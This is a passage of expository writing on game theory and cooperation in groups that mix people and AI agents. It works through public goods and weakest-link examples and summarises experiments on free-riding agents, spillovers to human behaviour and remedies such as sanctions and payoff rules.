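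Choices offset each other when a player has less reason to do something the more others do it. Suppose 100 sellers choose between two towns where buyers spend the same total amount. Eighty go where they always go, 50 to the north town and 30 to the south. The other 20 are payoff maximizers, and they all go south because there is less competition there. They make up for the imbalance among the other 80, so each town ends up with 50 sellers, as if all 100 were payoff maximizers.

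Agents correct the imbalance by noticing what the others are doing. Agents that merely played the equilibrium would not correct it. The towns are equally good in equilibrium, so such an agent might pick one at random, and 20 agents doing so would leave about 60 sellers in the north and 40 in the south.

Choices reinforce each other when a player has more reason to do something the more others do it. In the beauty contest, where the target is two thirds of the average guess, a higher average calls for a higher guess. Suppose 10% of a large group always guess 37, and the rest are payoff maximizers who know this. If the maximizers guessed zero, the average would be 3.7 and the best guess about 2.5. But if they all guess 2.5, the average rises, and so does the best guess. The maximizers end up guessing 6.2, which makes the average 9.3, two and a half times the 3.7 it would be if they guessed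 zero.

In social dilemmas with conditional cooperators, a selfish minority can also lead a fair-minded majority to stop cooperating. Camerer and Fehr point out that a minority who care about others can lead a selfish majority to cooperate. In the earlier ultimatum example, selfish proposers made everyone a fair offer once more than a third of responders would refuse a low one.

### One free rider among three people

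A public goods game shows how much one agent can hurt a group. Four players each receive 20 units per round for ten rounds, and every unit put into the common pot returns 0.4 units to each player.

Three of the players are people. They contribute all 20 units in the first round, and after that they match the average of what the other three members contributed in the round before. The fourth player is an AI agent that never contributes. In the second round, each person has seen two others contribute 20 and one contribute nothing, so they contribute 13.3. Their contributions shrink by a third every round:

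| Round | Each person contributes | The agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 44 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 36 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 30.7 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 24.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20.6 |

Over ten rounds the agent earns about 271 and each person about 212. If the agent had also matched the others, everyone would have kept contributing 20 and earned 320 each. The agent's strategy therefore earns it much more than its partners, but about 49 less than it would have earned by matching them.

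Contributing nothing is the equilibrium action in a single round and, by backward induction, in all ten. It doesn't maximize the agent's payoff here because the people aren't playing the equilibrium. Contributing one unit costs the agent 0.6 immediately, but it also raises each person's next contribution by a third of a unit. Together, those increases return 0.4 to the agent in the next round, two thirds of that in the round after, and so on. A payoff maximizer who knew how people respond would therefore contribute with two rounds still to come, when the unit returns 0.67 in total, but not with only one to come, when it returns 0.4.

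The agent therefore earns the most, 336, by contributing everything for eight rounds and nothing in the last two. Defecting only in the last round earns 332. Either way, a selfish agent that correctly predicts its partners' behavior looks cooperative for most of the game.

The damage grows quickly with the number of agents that never contribute:

| Agents that never contribute | Each agent earns | Each person earns | Group total |
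|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 320 | 1,280 |
| 1 | 271 | 212 | 906 |
| 2 | 224 | 194 | 836 |
| 3 | 208 | 188 | 812 |
| 4 | 200 | – | 800 |

One such agent destroys more than three quarters of what the group could gain by cooperating. With two or more, the people end up with less than the 200 they would have had if they had kept everything.

Defecting only in the last round is also less profitable when several players do it. A lone defector earns 332, but two earn 324 each, three earn 316 each and four earn 308 each. With three or more defectors, everyone would have earned more if all had contributed to the end. If all the players foresee the last-round defection, backward induction leads them to contribute nothing in any round, and they earn 200 each.

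One payoff maximizer among people who reciprocate can keep cooperation going for most of the game, but a group of payoff maximizers may never start cooperating if they expect each other to reason the same way.

### Groups made up of different models

Li and Shirado ran a similar test with language models. They formed groups of four from GPT-4o, which cooperated in most of their one-shot dilemmas, and the reasoning model o1, which mostly defected. They tried all five combinations, from four copies of GPT-4o to four copies of o1, and ran each 100 times. Each group played a public goods game for ten rounds. They told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so the models couldn't plan for a last round.

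Groups of four GPT-4o agents ended with 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents with 740. Mixed groups fell in between, earning less the more o1 agents they contained. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began by cooperating 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. As the rounds went on, GPT-4o cooperated less and o1 cooperated more, but GPT-4o changed more, so overall cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

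Within the mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but this doesn't show that a principal should choose o1. The free rider in the worked example also earned more than its partners, yet it would have earned even more by cooperating. To choose between models, a principal needs to know what the same group would have earned with a different agent in o1's place.

Some models don't adjust to their partners this way. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) built a network of eight agents from two copies each of four small open-weight models. In each of 16 rounds, an agent could pay $0.05 per partner to give each partner $0.10, and then had chances to add or drop partners. Phi3 cooperated only 28 to 37% of the time, depending on the shape of the network. Mistral still cooperated at least 94% of the time and Llama3 at least 87%, about as often as they did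 among copies of themselves.

That may reflect insensitivity to payoffs more than resilience. When told to maximize their own wealth, the agents cooperated more (89%) than under a neutral prompt (65%), although cooperating cost an agent money in every round. One free rider won't make a group of such agents stop cooperating, but the group will keep paying the free rider.

Agents that copy other players can also make it easier for selfish players to cooperate. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews a mathematical model by Hintze and Adami in which such agents lowered the threshold for cooperation in a public goods game. The game above suggests how this can happen. A unit normally returns 0.4 to the player who contributes it. If two of the other members are agents that copy that player exactly, every unit brings in two more and the player gets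 back 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so even a selfish player would contribute.

### People and AI agents in one group

Real people respond to each other less strongly than the people in the worked example do. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 participants played a ten-round public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. Each player had 100 tokens per round, and each contributed token returned 0.375 to every member. The researchers labelled the bot as either a human or an AI. It always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average. After each round, participants saw the group's total contribution but not each member's.

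Labelling the bot as AI made almost no difference to contributions, although the researchers had predicted a drop. Contributions were 0.4 tokens lower on average with the label, and they could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction.

The bot's strategy made little difference either. Contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 to 40, following much the same path whether the bot gave everything or nothing. These overlapping paths are better evidence than the researchers' regression, which found no significant effect of a free-riding bot. The regression controlled for what others had contributed in the previous round, and a free rider would lower people's contributions by lowering that amount. People contributed 0.14 tokens more for each extra token others had contributed, but the people in the worked example respond more than twice as strongly.

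One free-riding agent may therefore do much less harm among real people than the worked example suggests, at least where nobody can see who is free riding. Mutzner and colleagues think the bot's effect was diluted because there were two other human members and people saw only the group total. Their result is weak evidence about groups where most members are agents, or where each agent's choice is visible.

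Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, did vary the share of agents, in a game with no conflict of interest. In each of 40 rounds, randomly paired players described the same abstract shape, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The agents ran on an open-weight Qwen model. The researchers measured agreement by how similar the whole group's descriptions were in the last round:

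| Share of agents | Agreement in the last round |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

A few agents helped the group agree, but agents badly disrupted agreement when they made up a third of the group. The agents' descriptions were similar from the start, and the agents changed their wording less than people did. When there were few agents, they moved toward the people's descriptions. When they made up a third or half of the group, it was split between two ways of describing the shape. At 75%, the group agreed again, but on the agents' kind of description, using words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical" instead of the words people in mostly human groups had settled on, like "rabbit" and "sit".

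Either vocabulary is an equilibrium, because each player gains by using the words the others use. The trouble when a third of the players were agents came from a habit the agents shared and people didn't have. The same share of agents running a weaker version of the model left agreement at 0.73. Telling the original agents to stick to their own wording lowered agreement by nearly 10%. Telling them to adopt their partners' wording didn't improve agreement significantly, but it gave people more influence over what the group agreed on. The small gain when 12.5% of the players were agents is less certain, because that condition included only three agents.

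In Werner's pricing experiment, groups of two people and one program charged less than groups of three people or three programs. Tests with only people or only agents are therefore a poor guide to how mixed groups behave.

An agent can make a team worse even if it is better than a person at the task. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) had teams play a Nintendo Switch game and replaced one human player with a program. The teams did worse, although the program outperformed people at the game.

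### When others may be using AI

AI can change how people treat each other even if no agent takes part. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reports an online experiment in Bonn with the same payoffs as the worked example: four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token. Participants played once. The researchers told participants in both main groups that they were not allowed to consult AI. They told one group of 81 that this rule applied to everyone, and the other group of 80 that some of the other players might be using AI.

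Participants then played a weakest-link game. Each chose how many of 20 hours to put into a joint project, and earned one coin for each hour they kept plus 1.6 coins for each hour put in by the lowest contributor. Any outcome in which all four players choose the same number of hours is an equilibrium. Each player earns 32 coins if everyone puts in 20 hours, and 20 coins if everyone puts in zero.

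| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the public good | 9.5 tokens | 7.4 tokens | −22% |
| Effort in the weakest-link game | 12.6 hours | 10.4 hours | −18% |

Atella-Suri and Kube predicted the first drop but expected effort to rise, because AI advice might help players see that 20 hours was best for everyone. The drop in contributions is only just significant (p = 0.042), and the study used one-sided tests for its predictions, so it needs repeating.

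Participants expected others to contribute almost as much with AI (7.3 tokens) as without it (7.8). The contribution they thought others would consider appropriate fell further, from 8.6 to 6.6. They also felt less close to people who might be using AI. The share of conditional cooperators didn't fall, but they matched others' contributions less closely. People apparently felt less bound by a norm of contributing.

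It isn't clear that AI advice would make people more selfish. The researchers described the games to two models 100 times each and asked what to do. In the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast did so 43 times and recommended contributing everything 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended zero hours 81 times and Gemini recommended 20 hours 95 times.

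Both answers in the weakest-link game are equilibrium play, but they work badly together. If three people follow Gemini's usual advice and one follows ChatGPT's, the first three put in 20 hours each and earn nothing, while the fourth earns 20. Four people with the same adviser would earn at least 20 each. When choices reinforce each other this strongly, whether the agents expect the same equilibrium matters more than how rational they are.

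### Habits that carry over to other people

People may apply what they learn from machines to their dealings with each other. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments in which 4,171 participants played with a partner they believed to be a bot or a person, and then with a new human partner. Those who believed their first partner was a bot cooperated less with it and then less with the new person. A bot that played tit-for-tat raised later cooperation with people, while an uncooperative bot lowered it.

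If this holds outside the laboratory, a principal who deploys a selfish agent harms people who never deal with it, and a reciprocating agent does some good that its principal isn't rewarded for.

Unfair machines may also weaken people's willingness to punish wrongdoers, which human cooperation partly depends on. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) found that people who had been treated unfairly by an AI were less likely to punish human wrongdoers afterwards than people who had been treated unfairly by another person. The researchers attribute this to people blaming an AI less for an unfair outcome.

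An agent doesn't have to be selfish to have such effects. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to make way for each other. Automatic steering made the drivers less likely to return each other's concessions, even after the researchers switched it off. A machine that avoids every collision may deprive people of chances to learn to take turns. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two teamwork experiments in which exposure to AI changed people's shared language and how they related to each other, regardless of the AI's quality.

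Mutzner and colleagues found no carry-over. After the public goods game, participants played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with someone they believed to be a member of their group, and they cooperated about equally often whether or not the group had included a labelled AI. Harrell and Traeger's results may differ because their participants had dealt with a bot directly, while Mutzner and colleagues' participants had never seen what the AI itself did.

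All these effects are short-term. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish a habit that outlasts one encounter from a social norm, which also requires people to expect the behavior from each other and reinforce it. Researchers would have to follow the same people over a long period to establish that AI is changing norms.

### Remedies that don't depend on the agents' motives

Nobody controls which agents other people deploy. A group or market therefore needs rules that work with fair-minded agents, payoff maximizers and people alike.

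Disclosure is the simplest remedy, but the evidence on it conflicts. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, people reacted badly only when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding, but in the Bonn experiment, uncertainty alone was enough to lower cooperation. Disclosure could therefore reduce suspicion in one setting and provoke the machine penalty in another. Secrecy also has a drawback, because Dvorak and colleagues' participants delegated more decisions to the model when they didn't have to reveal it. Atella-Suri and Kube suggest, but haven't tested, giving everyone access to the same tool or the same recommendation, which would at least prevent the clash between Gemini's advice and ChatGPT's.

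Disclosing what an agent has done in the past may help more than disclosing that it is a machine. In the worked example, suppose the three people can see who contributed and can exclude the agent after the first round. They then earn 24 a round among themselves, or 240 over the game, compared with 212 if they keep a free rider. The excluded agent ends with 224. An agent that foresees this will contribute for most of the game, whatever its objective. But reputation works only if everyone can see individual contributions and an agent can't return under another name. Hiding individual contributions may also be what protected the AI-labelled bots from a machine penalty in Mutzner and colleagues' groups.

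Sanctions let a group keep the agent and change its incentives. Contributing 20 units costs the agent 12 in that round, so a fine of more than 12 for not contributing makes contributing worthwhile even for a selfish player. If members can spend one unit to take three from another player, as in the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, spending just over four units is enough. A person who pays all of this receives eight units from each round in which the agent then contributes fully, but each member would still rather someone else paid.

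A fine deters an agent only if its designer or principal has made it respond to losses. People seem to accept that this is possible. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi et al., 2023), participants believed that bots are programmed to act as if they want money, though they didn't believe that bots want it.

Sanctions can also do harm. The o3-mini groups that punished most earned less than groups of complete free riders would have. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) notes that the sanctions that sustain cooperation can also enforce harmful norms. For example, sellers could use the same fine to punish anyone who cut prices.

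A stronger remedy is to change the payoffs so that cooperating is a dominant strategy. The economist Josef Falkinger proposed such a rule in 1996. In the worked example, it could pay each member 0.7 units for every unit they contribute above the other three members' average, and charge them 0.7 for every unit below it. These payments always sum to zero, so the group needs no outside money. Contributing a unit costs 0.6 and now brings in 0.7 whatever the others do, so a selfish player contributes everything. When everyone does, no payments are made and each member earns 32 a round.

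Under such a rule, equilibrium-style agents become good partners. They may even be more reliable than agents that respond less to payoffs, as the reasoning models were in the harmony game. But someone has to measure every contribution, collect the payments and know enough about the game to set the rate.

### Incentives that displace voluntary cooperation

The main objection to rules designed for selfish agents is that they may change people's motives. A payment can weaken a person's other motives by turning a favor or a duty into a transaction, although economists usually treat incentives as adding to those motives. In a 2000 study, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had day-care centers in Haifa fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents rose, and it didn't fall back when the centers dropped the fine.

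In a mixed group, a small reward can be worse than none. Suppose each unit contributed to the common pot costs the contributor 0.6, and a person gets satisfaction worth 0.7 from contributing it. The person contributes, but a selfish agent doesn't. If the group then introduces a reward of 0.3 per unit, the agent would still lose 0.3 on each unit, so it still contributes nothing. If the reward also cuts the person's satisfaction to 0.2, contributing is worth only 0.5 to them, so they stop contributing. A reward of 0.7 would have led both to contribute, even if it had eliminated the person's satisfaction.

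This argues for either no incentives or incentives strong enough to work even if every agent is selfish. But strong incentives only secure behavior that the group can measure. People who have stopped caring may do less of what the incentives don't cover, such as helping a colleague or reporting a mistake.

A group could avoid this problem by applying the rule only to AI agents and making their principals pay. People could then keep cooperating for their own reasons, without anyone putting a price on it. But the group would need a reliable way to tell agents from people, and the rule would not cover a person who secretly follows an AI's advice.
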